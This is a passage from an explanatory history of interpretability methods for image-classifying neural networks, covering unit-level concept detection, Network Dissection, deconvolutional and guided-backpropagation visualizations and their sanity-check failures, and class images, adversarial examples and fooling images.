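The paper concludes that training on unlabelled frames produced neurons that "function as detectors" for faces, bodies and cat faces, which is a strong claim but narrower than the headlines. That wording rests on the assumption that a single unit is the right place to look for a concept.

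### Random directions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) challenged this assumption. Dumitru Erhan, who had led the Montreal work and was now at Google, was a co-author. The paper is better known for introducing adversarial examples, but its first experiment concerns the practice of explaining a unit by its top-activating images.

The activations of a layer with $n$ units can be written as a list of $n$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, or equivalently as a point in an $n$-dimensional space. Looking at one unit means measuring how far the point lies along one axis of that space. But one can also measure along any other direction $v$, by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results:

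$$\langle \phi(x), v \rangle = \sum_i v_i\, \phi_i(x).$$

Suppose a layer has two units, and a photograph of a cat gives activations (4, 0), one of a car gives (0, 4), and one of a cat sitting on a car gives (3, 3). The plain cat activates the first unit most. Projecting the three activations onto the direction (0.71, 0.71) gives 2.8, 2.8 and 4.3, so the cat on the car scores highest in that direction.

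Szegedy and colleagues drew random directions and, for each one, collected the images outside the training set that scored highest. They did this for a network trained on MNIST digits and for AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. In the digit network, for instance, they described one unit as sensitive to a diagonal straight stroke and one random direction as sensitive to a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that individual units have no special status.

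If this is right, a row of cats at the top of a unit's list is weak evidence that the unit is a cat detector, because an arbitrary mixture of units might produce an equally tidy row. This could happen because similar photographs tend to produce similar activations throughout a layer. When one picture of a spaniel scores very high along some direction, other pictures of spaniels probably will too, whatever the direction is.

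However, the evidence was informal. The paper shows rows of images and leaves readers to judge whether each row looks coherent, without any count or independent raters. People are good at finding something that ten pictures have in common. The researchers used Le and colleagues' network to study adversarial examples, but they ran the random-direction experiment only on the other two networks. Nobody had checked whether a random mixture of units in Le and colleagues' network could match the cat unit's 74.8 percent.

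### Counting concepts before and after a rotation

A group at MIT replaced the visual judgement with a score. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset called Broden, in which labels mark where each of 1,197 concepts appears, most of them down to the pixel. The concepts range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. What they call a unit is a whole channel, and they tested each channel as follows:

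1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions.
2. For each image, enlarge the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that both the channel and the label mark by the number that at least one of them marks, adding up over the dataset. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
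4. Give the channel the label of its best-matching concept, and count it as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

If a channel marks 60 pixels, a cat covers 100, and 40 of them coincide, the IoU is 40 / (60 + 100 − 40) = 0.33. The required 0.04 is very lenient, since two areas of 100 pixels each would pass with only 8 in common. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

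They also asked people whether the labels fitted the image patches that activated each channel most. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by humans. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37 percent of the automatic labels.

To test the claim about random directions, the group applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of that last convolutional layer, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all 256. In the example with cats and cars, a rotation by 45 degrees could replace the two units with 0.71 times their sum and 0.71 times their difference. The cat then gives (2.8, 2.8) and the car gives (2.8, −2.8). The first new unit responds equally to both, but no information is lost, because reversing the rotation recovers the original activations.

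The rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80 percent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If single units had no special status, the number should have stayed about the same, though the concepts might have changed. A weaker network can't explain the loss, because the rotated layer is exactly as useful for classification, provided the next layer undoes the rotation.

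In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet objects. The number of detectors fell in both, though less in the ImageNet network, which had fewer to begin with. When they retrained the layers above a rotated layer without undoing the rotation, accuracy reached 51.7 percent, compared with 51.9 percent when they retrained above the original layer. A network can evidently perform almost as well without concepts aligned with its units, but ordinary training aligns some of them anyway.

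The longer paper also helps explain what Szegedy and colleagues had seen. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a mixture of channels looked highly consistent, but the mixture had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single channel. A short row of top images can't show this difference. *Feature Visualization* (2017) found both results broadly right, in that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units.

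The reply also has limits. A channel can score only on concepts that Broden contains, so a direction that matched a coherent pattern Broden doesn't label would count as a failure. Random directions are also a weak baseline. Even if units do better than random mixtures, some carefully chosen mixtures might do better than units.

### How much one unit holds

A unit that matches a concept better than a random mixture does may still respond to many other things. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured how well 5,210 units and channels in the upper hidden layers of AlexNet separated one ImageNet class from the rest, using the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. A true grandmother cell would activate more for every image of its class than for any other image. None of the units came close to this. Even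 the most selective ones missed many members of their class, responded to many other images, or did both. Earlier work using network dissection had described units in two newer networks as object detectors, and the same was true of the ones Gale, Martin and colleagues checked.

They also found that judging a unit by its 60 top images overestimates its selectivity. Each class had about 720 correctly classified photographs, so all 60 images could show the same kind of object while the unit stayed inactive for more than 90 percent of that class. The same objection applies to the 48 faces at the top of Le and colleagues' list.

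A unit can also respond to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* includes one whose optimized images show cats, foxes and cars, an early example of what researchers later called a polysemantic neuron. Several units can also respond to the same concept. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found more than one channel for airplanes and more than one for heads in a newer scene-recognition network. The best-known airplane channel distinguished airplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6 percent accuracy, on a measure where guessing gives 50 percent.

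The 2020 experiments also tested whether the network used such channels, by setting them to zero. The intact network told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 percent accuracy. Removing the four channels most important for "ski resort", which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced that to 64.0 percent. Removing the top 20 of the layer's 512 channels reduced it to 53.5 percent, close to guessing, while accuracy across all 365 kinds of scene barely changed. With only those 20 left in the layer, the network still recognized ski resorts with 77.7 percent accuracy.

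## New York University, 2013: the deconvolutional network

In the same years, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus at New York University were developing the deconvnet. They objected that activation maximization needs a carefully chosen starting image and that its result gives no information about the variations a unit tolerates. Their method instead uses several real photographs for each unit. Its name and most of its components come from networks their group had built earlier to learn from unlabelled images.

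### Networks that compose images

*Deconvolutional Networks* (Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) describes a network that runs in the opposite direction from an ordinary convolutional network. It composes an image from channels of activations:

$$y_c = \sum_{k} z_k * f_{k,c}$$

Here $y_c$ is one colour of the image, $z_k$ is the $k$-th channel, $f_{k,c}$ is the filter that connects the two, and $*$ is convolution. All images share the same filters, but the computer has to find separate activations to reproduce each image.

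In signal processing, deconvolution means undoing a convolution. For example, blurring a photograph is a convolution, and recovering the sharp photograph is a deconvolution. Finding the activations behind an image is the same kind of problem, but with many filters at once, and the group adapted deblurring algorithms to solve it. Many sets of activations would reproduce the same image, so they added a penalty that favours sets with few active positions.

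The next version had four layers with max pooling between them. Max pooling discards the position of each maximum, so an activation can't be mapped back to pixels in a unique way. In *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011) recorded those positions for each image and called them switches. To see what a channel had learned, they found its strongest activation in the training set and mapped it back to pixels using that image's switches.

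The researchers also tested how much the switches mattered by changing them before reconstructing images from the 25 strongest activations in a layer. Spreading each value evenly over its pooling region blurred the image, and putting it at the centre of the region made the parts jitter. A classifier using these reconstructions was also less accurate.

In the thesis *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Zeiler (2014) explains why the group then turned to classifiers. Without labels, the group had found it hard to match the best recognition methods, and adding labels to the training objective made the network unstable. Finding the activations also took many rounds of computation per image, which was too slow for millions of images. At nearly the same time, AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the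 runner-up.

The 2013 deconvnet still maps activations back to pixels, but it no longer searches for those activations. It takes its filters from a trained classifier and passes one activation back through them once. "Transposed convolution" is a more accurate name for the filtering step, which isn't deconvolution in the signal-processing sense.

### From one activation to pixels

The procedure has six steps:

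1. Run a photograph through the classifier. In every pooling region, record which position held the maximum. These records are the switches.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the region with zeros.
4. Rectify: apply ReLU to the result.
5. Filter: apply the layer's filters in transposed form, which gives values for the layer below.
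6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 down to the pixels, skipping step 3 where a layer has no pooling.

In the forward pass, a filter turns a patch of values into one activation. The transposed filter multiplies one activation by the filter's weights and spreads the products over the patch. Where patches overlap, the deconvolutional network sums the products.

The toy filter, with −1 in its left column and 1 in its right, gave four activations that formed a single pooling region:

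```
activations    pooled    unpooled    pixels
2 0            2         2 0         -2 2 0
1 0                      0 0         -2 2 0
                                      0 0 0
```

The maximum was at the top left, so the switch puts the 2 back there. The transposed filter then draws a dark-to-bright edge in the top left corner of the image. The activation of 1 at the bottom left is missing because max pooling discarded it.

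This doesn't undo the convolution. Applying the original filter to the new patch gives (−1 × −2) + (1 × 2) + (−1 × −2) + (1 × 2) = 8, but we started from an activation of 2.

If the white bar in the toy image moves one column to the right, the pooled value stays the same. But the maximum is now at the top right, so the deconvnet draws the edge one column further right. The two deconvnet images differ only because their switches differ. Zeiler found a large effect of this kind in a classifier that chose its pooling positions at random, with probabilities that depended on the photograph. When he made every position equally likely, almost all the structure in the projected image of a horse disappeared. Later researchers therefore asked how much of a deconvnet image comes from the photograph.

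Rectification also affects what the image can show. Suppose a second-layer unit has a weight of 3 to one first-layer channel and −1 to another. An activation of 2 sends 6 down to the first channel and −2 to the second, and rectification turns the −2 into 0. The pattern that would have lowered the unit's activation therefore does not appear in the image.

Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that because the classifier's activations are never negative after ReLU, the reconstructed activations shouldn't be either. They had also tried zeroing the positions that ReLU had set to zero in the forward pass, as backpropagation does, but found the results "significantly less clear". They reported no other test of the two rules, and a clearer picture isn't necessarily more accurate. Simonyan and colleagues worked out how the deconvnet relates to the gradient.

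### The top nine activations in each layer

Zeiler and Fergus used the heading "Feature Visualization" for their passage on what the network had learned, four years before Google's article of that name, but they applied the phrase to images projected from photographs.

Zeiler and Fergus picked channels at random and found each one's nine strongest activations across ImageNet's validation photographs, which the network hadn't trained on. They projected each activation separately and printed the nine results beside the matching patches of the photographs. Similar projections from very different patches would suggest which variations have little effect on the channel.

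The patterns became more complex with depth. Second-layer channels responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer channels responded to textures, including mesh patterns and printed text. Fourth-layer channels were more specific to certain classes, with one for dogs' faces and another for birds' legs. The fifth layer had channels for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in various poses.

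The best argument for the method is the fifth-layer channel whose projections picked out the grass in the background of nine photographs. Nine projections that agree are better evidence than one, because the method is unlikely to have picked out the grass every time by mistake. Zeiler and Fergus could have tested this further by covering the grass in some of the photographs and the foreground objects in others, but the paper describes no such test for this channel.

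The nine images may be unrepresentative, as with any set of top-activating images. In earlier work on an unsupervised network for handwritten digits, Zeiler had sampled activations from a channel's whole range and projected those, because this gave "a less biased view" than taking the largest few. The 2013 paper went back to projecting the largest activations.

Zeiler and Fergus also projected each channel's single strongest activation at eight points during training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50. Some pictures changed abruptly from one point to the next, which they attributed to a different photograph producing the strongest activation. An abrupt change in the picture therefore doesn't mean that the channel itself changed abruptly.

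### Smaller filters and a shorter stride

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to look for faults in AlexNet's design. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing artifacts, which they blamed on the first layer's stride of 4, meaning that its filters moved four pixels at a time.

Aliasing makes a fine pattern look like a coarser one. If stripes repeat every 5 pixels and the filter takes a reading every 4 pixels (a stride of 4), the readings fall at points 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of the stripe pattern before returning to 0. The readings repeat only after 20 pixels, as they would for stripes four times as wide. A stride of 2 gives enough readings to tell the two patterns apart.

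Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones, and the aliasing disappeared from the second-layer projections.

The modified network was also more accurate. Zeiler and Fergus measured top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct class isn't among the network's five best guesses. On the 50,000 validation photographs, their copy of AlexNet had an error of 18.1 percent and the modified network had 16.5 percent, a difference of about 800 mistakes.

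It's less clear how much the deconvnet contributed to this improvement. First-layer filters can be printed directly, so the new method was needed only to find evidence of aliasing in the second layer. The shorter stride also gave the first layer four times as many positions, which increased computation and captured more detail from the image. Zeiler and Fergus changed the second layer's stride from 1 to 2 at the same time and didn't report the effect of each change separately. They also didn't compare their changes with ones chosen without seeing the pictures.

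The nearest thing to such a comparison is in Zeiler's thesis. It describes a network that keeps the 11-by-11 filters and the stride of 4 but has more channels in the third, fourth and fifth layers. Zeiler arrived at this design by varying the sizes of the layers and measuring the error. The published paper adds a network with both changes:

| Top-5 validation error (percent) | Original layers 3–5 | Wider layers 3–5 |
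|---|---|---|
| 11-by-11 filters, stride 4 | 18.1 | 16.4 |
| 7-by-7 filters, stride 2 | 16.5 | 16.0 |

Trial and error with layer sizes therefore improved the network as much as the change based on the pictures. The comparison isn't exact, because the published paper describes a training step that scales down overly strong first-layer filters, and the thesis doesn't mention it. Widening the layers also added many weights, whereas the smaller filters reduced the number in the first layer. The two changes together worked better than either alone, so the pictures led to an improvement beyond what widening the layers gave.

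An early version of the paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), also describes the wider network. In its abstract, Zeiler and Fergus credited the experiments on individual layers with leading them to better designs, but in the published abstract they credited the visualizations instead.

Zeiler made a similar claim when he won the classification task in the 2013 ImageNet contest under the name of his company, Clarifai. He wrote in his team description in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) that the deconvnet had made it clearer why the network performed well, and that he had used this to choose "a powerful architecture". An average of several such networks had an error of 11.7 percent without extra training data. Zeiler and Fergus's joint entry had an error of 13.5 percent. Andrew Howard reached 13.6 percent using more varied versions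 of the training photographs and networks that worked at different resolutions, and he doesn't mention visualization in his description. Zeiler built very good networks while using the deconvnet, but the contest results don't show how good they would have been without it.

### Covering parts of the photograph

In their 2018 survey of visualization methods, *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, Qin, Yu and colleagues wrote that the deconvnet can "link the neurons and the meaning of input data directly". Zeiler and Fergus's main evidence for such a link was an occlusion experiment. They moved a grey square across a photograph, ran the network at each position, and recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of one fifth-layer channel, the one that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

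In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the projection for the strongest channel showed the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the channel's activation fell. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the projection "genuinely corresponds to the image structure that stimulates that feature map", and that this validated their other visualizations.

The test is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the deconvnet's switches or transposed filters, so it could have revealed a projection that picked out the wrong part of the photograph. But it only checks location. The square hides the face's shape, colour and texture together, so the drop in activation doesn't show which of them the channel depended on. A plain crop of the dog's face would have passed the same test, though it lacks the detail that is supposed to make a projection more informative than a crop.

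The thesis shows results for four photographs, with one channel from the top convolutional layer for each. These results give little support to the projections from hundreds of other channels, especially those in lower layers. The grey square also adds edges, which could change a unit's activation even where the square hides nothing important.

Zeiler and Fergus also argued that, because the network learned to tell classes apart, the projections implicitly show which parts of a photograph help it do so. The same experiment gives a reason to doubt this. The claim seemed to hold for the Pomeranian photograph, where covering the dog's face made the correct class much less likely, and the network's best guess became "tennis ball" as long as the ball was visible. But in a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest channel responded to writing on the car, while the class probability depended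 most on the wheel. In one labelled "Afghan hound", the strongest channel responded to faces, but the network's answer depended on the dog. Zeiler explained that the classifier combines many channels, so the projection from the strongest one needn't show what decided the answer.

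## How much of a deconvolution image comes from the photograph

A deconvnet image may show a dog's face because the chosen unit detects faces, or because the photograph contains one and the method would have drawn it for almost any unit. Zeiler and Fergus wrote that a projection resembles a small piece of the original photograph, since the switches come from it. Later researchers tried to find out how much the image depends on the choice of unit.

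### The one difference from the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with backpropagation one type of layer at a time.

At a convolutional layer, backpropagation applies the layer's filters in flipped form, as the deconvnet does. At a max-pooling layer, backpropagation sends the whole signal to the position that held the maximum, as the deconvnet's switches do. The methods differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation passes a value back if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet does so if the value being passed back is positive.

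Suppose three units had forward inputs of (2, −1, 3) and the signal returning from above is (−1, 4, 2). The table also includes guided backpropagation, a later method that applies both conditions:

| Rule | Passes a value on if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the forward input was positive | (−1, 0, 2) |
| Deconvnet | the returning value is positive | (0, 4, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | both were positive | (0, 0, 2) |

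The middle unit was inactive for this photograph, and a small change in its input would have had no effect, but the deconvnet still passes on its 4. The left-hand unit was active and lowered the chosen unit's activation, but the deconvnet drops its −1. A deconvnet image therefore lacks the exact meaning of the gradient, which measures how much the activation would change if a pixel changed slightly.

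The comparison also showed how to apply the idea beyond convolutional layers, because backpropagation works in any layer. So later tests could include the output units for whole classes.

### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues at the University of Freiburg introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They had trained an ImageNet network that shrank its feature maps with stride-2 convolutions instead of max pooling. A network without max pooling has no switches, so they could run the deconvnet without a photograph.

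This produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognizable structure for the higher ones. The Freiburg group reasoned that a lower-layer unit responds to roughly one pattern, while a higher-layer unit responds to so many variations that no single image represents it. They concluded that getting a reasonable picture of a higher unit requires starting from a particular photograph. They also acknowledged that a deconvnet that uses switches "does not directly visualize learned features".

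Guided backpropagation uses the photograph to determine which units were active, and it gave sharp images even without switches. Springenberg and colleagues compared it with the deconvnet by replacing the strides in their trained network with max pooling, which gave them switches to record. The deconvnet failed completely without the switches, while guided backpropagation worked equally well either way. Adding the pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner images.

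Guided backpropagation probably produces sharper images because fewer contributions cancel out. In an ordinary gradient, each pixel's value is the sum of many positive and negative contributions, and the result often looks like noise. Guided backpropagation removes negative values at every ReLU, along with anything that would pass through an inactive unit. The remaining contributions come from filters that matched something in the photograph, so they tend to add up to its edges and textures. But this could also make the image a clearer copy of the photograph without showing more accurately what the unit responds to. The Freiburg group judged the methods by how the images looked, which can't distinguish between these possibilities.

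### Changing the unit but not the photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested this directly. They treated the deconvnet as one member of a family of reversed networks, defined by three choices:

- whether to put each pooled value back at the position its switch recorded or simply at the centre of its region
- whether to apply the ReLU mask, a record of which units had positive inputs in the forward pass
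- whether to apply another ReLU to the returning signal

The switches, the mask and the extra ReLU can each be used or left out, which gives eight combinations. The deconvnet uses the switches and the extra ReLU, the gradient uses the switches and the mask, and a combination very similar to guided backpropagation uses all three. On a photograph of a trilobite, only the versions with the extra ReLU recovered the edges. The mask made the result considerably sharper, and the switches helped only slightly.

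When a reversed network uses switches or masks, the image it produces depends on both the chosen unit and the information recorded from the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the recorded information from a photograph of a house and changed the unit. They started from the most active unit, then a random unit, then a random positive mixture of all the units. The resulting images barely differed, particularly in the deeper layers. This was true of the deconvnet, the gradient and the combined method.

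They gave a "partially negative" answer to the question of whether such images are useful for visualizing units. Zeiler and Fergus's top-activating photographs were already informative about each channel. The projection was supposed to add information about which part of the photograph matters to that particular channel, but the experiment suggests that it adds little of this in deep layers. However, the evidence is visual, and the paper prints the comparison for only one photograph.

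The size of the image can also be misleading. A projection from the last pooling layer covers only part of the photograph, which can suggest that the unit responds specifically to what that part shows. Mahendran and Vedaldi got projections of the same size from a network with random weights, because the size depends on the unit's receptive field and not on anything the network has learned.

To measure how much information about a photograph the switches and masks contain, they trained further networks to reconstruct photographs with different amounts of this information. The error was 36 percent lower with switches alone than with masks alone. With both, it was 15 percent lower than with switches alone. So the switches contain more information about the photograph, even though the masks sharpen the images more.

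The switches record only where the maximum was, and the masks record only whether the input was positive, so neither stores how strong an activation was. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared this to a familiar result about images described as sums of waves. If we keep every wave's position but randomize its strength, the edges of the original image are still recognizable. Similarly, a reversed network can draw the house from the switches and masks even when the signal from the chosen unit is random.

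They also tested whether the images could locate the main object in a photograph. For each of 4,276 ImageNet photographs, they made an image from AlexNet's highest-scoring class unit and gave it to a standard program that cuts out objects. The average overlap with the true outline (IoU) was 57.1 percent for the gradient and 55.6 percent for the combined method. The deconvnet reached 48.3 percent, barely more than the 46.3 percent from using the same blurred spot for every photograph, and it labelled fewer pixels correctly than the spot did. Much of the accuracy clearly comes from the cutting program, but the gradient and the combined method do help find the object. However, both tend to find whatever object is prominent, whichever class unit they start from.

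Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that activation maximization doesn't have this problem. It starts from noise, and the switches and masks change with the image during the search.

### Recovering a cat from random weights

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained mathematically why the photograph dominates. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, using random weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation from any class output approximately reproduces the input image.

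A patch of only two pixels shows why. Let the patch be (1, 0) and the filters be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two filters give sums of 1, so their units are active. The other two give −1, so theirs are inactive. Suppose a signal of 1 returns to each unit:

- Guided backpropagation adds up the two active filters and gets (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the strength.
- The deconvnet, without pooling, adds up all four filters and gets (0, 0).

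If the signal for the filter (1, −1) were −1 instead, the gradient would subtract that filter and give (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch. Guided backpropagation would leave the filter out and give (1, 1), which is partly right. With many random filters, the errors average out because every active filter points at least slightly in the direction of the patch.

Max pooling makes the deconvnet behave similarly. The maximum in a pooling region usually comes from an active unit, so the switches exclude most inactive units, much as the masks do. The match isn't perfect, because pooling also discards active units that weren't the maximum. Nie and colleagues suggested this might explain the odd textures in deconvnet images.

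They checked these predictions on a photograph of a tabby cat, using a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat, while the deconvnet produced noise. Once they added max pooling, the deconvnet showed the cat too. With VGG-16, a much deeper network, both methods reproduced even the cat's fine details, although the weights were random. None of these networks had been trained, so a clear image of a cat is not evidence that a unit detects cats.

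Small filters are important for recovering the photograph. Each filter in the random network covers 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 values, and a few hundred filters are enough to roughly recover a patch of that size. In a network where every hidden unit received the whole photograph, 4,096 units produced only noise. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller version of the photograph, the image was worse than one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

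### From random networks to trained ones

The proof doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights aren't random. Nie and colleagues argued that training makes the recovery partial, because the first layer filters out patches without edges and higher layers filter out more. They also argued that all units in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16 would produce nearly the same image, so any positive mixture of them would too. Their evidence was that two of these units had very similar weight histograms. This is weak support, since two units can have the same weight values in completely different positions.

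Their experiments on the trained network are more convincing. For each of 10,000 photographs, they used each method to make images for two randomly chosen classes, then measured the distance between the two images. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient image changed considerably, but the other two stayed almost the same.

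This seems to conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that gradient images also barely changed, but the groups may have compared the images differently. Two gradient images can look alike because their bright speckles are in the same general area, yet differ at almost every pixel. A large distance also doesn't show that the gradient highlights the right pixels for each class, because the distances were large in the random network too.

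People also had trouble telling the classes apart. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes an experiment with photographs that each contained objects from two classes. Forty-three people looked at images made for one of the classes and tried to identify which one. They were right 53.3 percent of the time with deconvolution and 44.4 percent with guided backpropagation, when guessing would give 50 percent. The paper describes the guided backpropagation images as more attractive than the deconvolution images.

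Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed the problem for a wider range of methods. On 200 photographs, the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and several related methods produced nearly the same images for the correct class as for a random class. They rejected an earlier suggestion that missing masks and switches cause this. Guided backpropagation uses the masks, and any switches there are, but still barely distinguishes the classes, which supports their view. They stress the importance of negative values, which both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet discard.

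The networks may also be part of the cause. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) found in *There and Back Again* that trained networks' features are less specific to a class in layers closer to the input. Any method that draws its result in pixels has to pass through those layers.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports that guided backpropagation, applied to an X-ray, produced almost indistinguishable images for a trained network and one with random weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails such checks.

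### What the images still tell us

What a network has learned must affect its deconvnet and guided backpropagation images, because the images Nie and colleagues made from trained networks leave out much of the background that random networks reproduce. Their conclusion that such images are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions therefore goes too far.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) make this case in more detail in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They proved a version of the recovery result that doesn't need normally distributed weights, only weights that favour no particular direction. But they interpret the images as showing which information from the photograph the network uses. In one experiment, they set most of the weights in the top layers to zero instead of replacing them with random ones. The images lost much of their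 content, so some changes to those layers do affect the images.

Zheng and colleagues also fed guided backpropagation images back into a network trained on small photographs. When the evidence for the network's original answer stayed about the same, that answer was more likely to be correct. This suggests the images can preserve information that matters to the network's decision, but it doesn't show that an image reflects one unit more than another.

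The projections that picked out grass in nine photographs are reasonable evidence that information about the grass reached the fifth layer, but weaker evidence that the projected channel detects grass. This is especially so because Mahendran and Vedaldi found little difference between units in AlexNet's last pooling layer, which comes directly after the fifth convolutional layer. A better test would be to project other channels from the same positions in the same photographs. If those images showed the grass just as clearly, the projections would be no evidence of what sets this channel apart.

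## Class images and fooling images, 2013–2014

Activation maximization doesn't need a photograph, so no photograph can dominate the result. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet classifier, which they believed nobody had done before. Their network was a narrower version of AlexNet with a top-5 error of 17.7 percent. They pictured the output units for whole classes, so readers could compare each picture with its class name.

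### A class score with a penalty

For a class $c$, Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image

$$\underset{I}{\arg\max}\; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2,$$

where $S_c(I)$ is the class score for image $I$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on its squared norm. The Montreal group had fixed the norm in advance. Here the image can grow stronger as long as the score rises faster than the penalty. For the Montreal section's two-input unit with weights $w = (3, 4)$, the best image is $w/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 2.5$ that is (0.6, 0.8), the same image as with a fixed norm of 1, and halving $\lambda$ doubles its strength.

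The search began with an image of zeros. The network had learned from photographs with the average training photograph subtracted, so an image of zeros represented that average. The penalty therefore kept the result close to the average, which the researchers added back at the end.

They maximized the class score instead of the probability. The network's last step, called softmax, computes the probability as

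$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}},$$

which also depends on the scores of all the other classes. Suppose the only classes are fox and dog, and both scores are 2, so each has a probability of 50 percent. Raising the fox score to 4 makes the fox probability 88 percent, but so does lowering the dog score to 0. A search for high probability could remove signs of a dog without adding any of a fox. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximizing the probability too, and the results were less clear.

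The class images contain recognizable parts, such as dogs' faces, foxes' ears and cup handles. But the parts are faint, overlap, and appear several times in one image without forming a whole animal or object. This is unsurprising because the filters are the same at every position, so a second pair of ears can raise the fox score again. The penalty, like a fixed norm, doesn't favour one complete fox over several pairs of ears.

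### The same search, started at a photograph

Szegedy and colleagues ran almost the same search in the paper that compared single units with random directions. They started from a photograph $x$, chose a wrong class $l$, and looked for a change $r$ that minimized

$$c|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x + r,\, l),$$

with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the probability of the wrong class rises, and $c$ sets the penalty on the size of the change. The main difference is that Simonyan and colleagues penalized distance from the average photograph, while Szegedy and colleagues penalized distance from one particular photograph.

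The results are adversarial examples, images that look unchanged to people but the network misclassifies. AlexNet classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every image they tried. They also added a car classifier to Le and colleagues' network, the one with the cat neuron, and made it miss cars in the same way.

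The direction of the change matters far more than its size. In networks trained on handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of strength 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still got 51 percent of them right.

A unit that adds up the 150,528 weighted values of a full-size colour image can show why. Suppose each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and we change every value by 0.007, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds only 0.00007 to the activation, but together they add about 10.5. If this is a class score and the other scores stay the same, the odds of that class rise more than 30,000-fold. If we instead moved each value up or down at random by the same amount, the changes would mostly cancel out and typically move the activation by about 0.03. With only four inputs, the well-chosen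 changes would add 0.00028.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are close enough to linear, since their ReLU units are linear whenever they are active, that a single step along the signs of the gradient should fool them without any further search. With the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, they got GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier, to label a panda as a gibbon. A larger step left handwritten digits readable but made another network misclassify 89.4 percent of them.

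### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced what they called fooling images, which people can't recognize at all but a network assigns to a class with high probability. They had hoped the images would be recognizable. Adversarial examples, by contrast, still look like ordinary photographs.

Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The program keeps the best image so far for every class. It repeatedly picks one of these, alters it at random, and runs the result through the network. If the new image gets a higher confidence for some class than that class's current best, it takes its place. The group stored the images in two ways:

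- The direct encoding stores separate numbers for every pixel. The images start as random noise, and the program alters some of the numbers independently.
- The indirect encoding stores a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. This network contains functions such as sines and bell curves, so one alteration can add stripes or symmetry to the whole image.

The indirect encoding can produce recognizable pictures, as it had on a website where people chose which images to breed from. AlexNet's labels for these pictures often matched the names people had given them.

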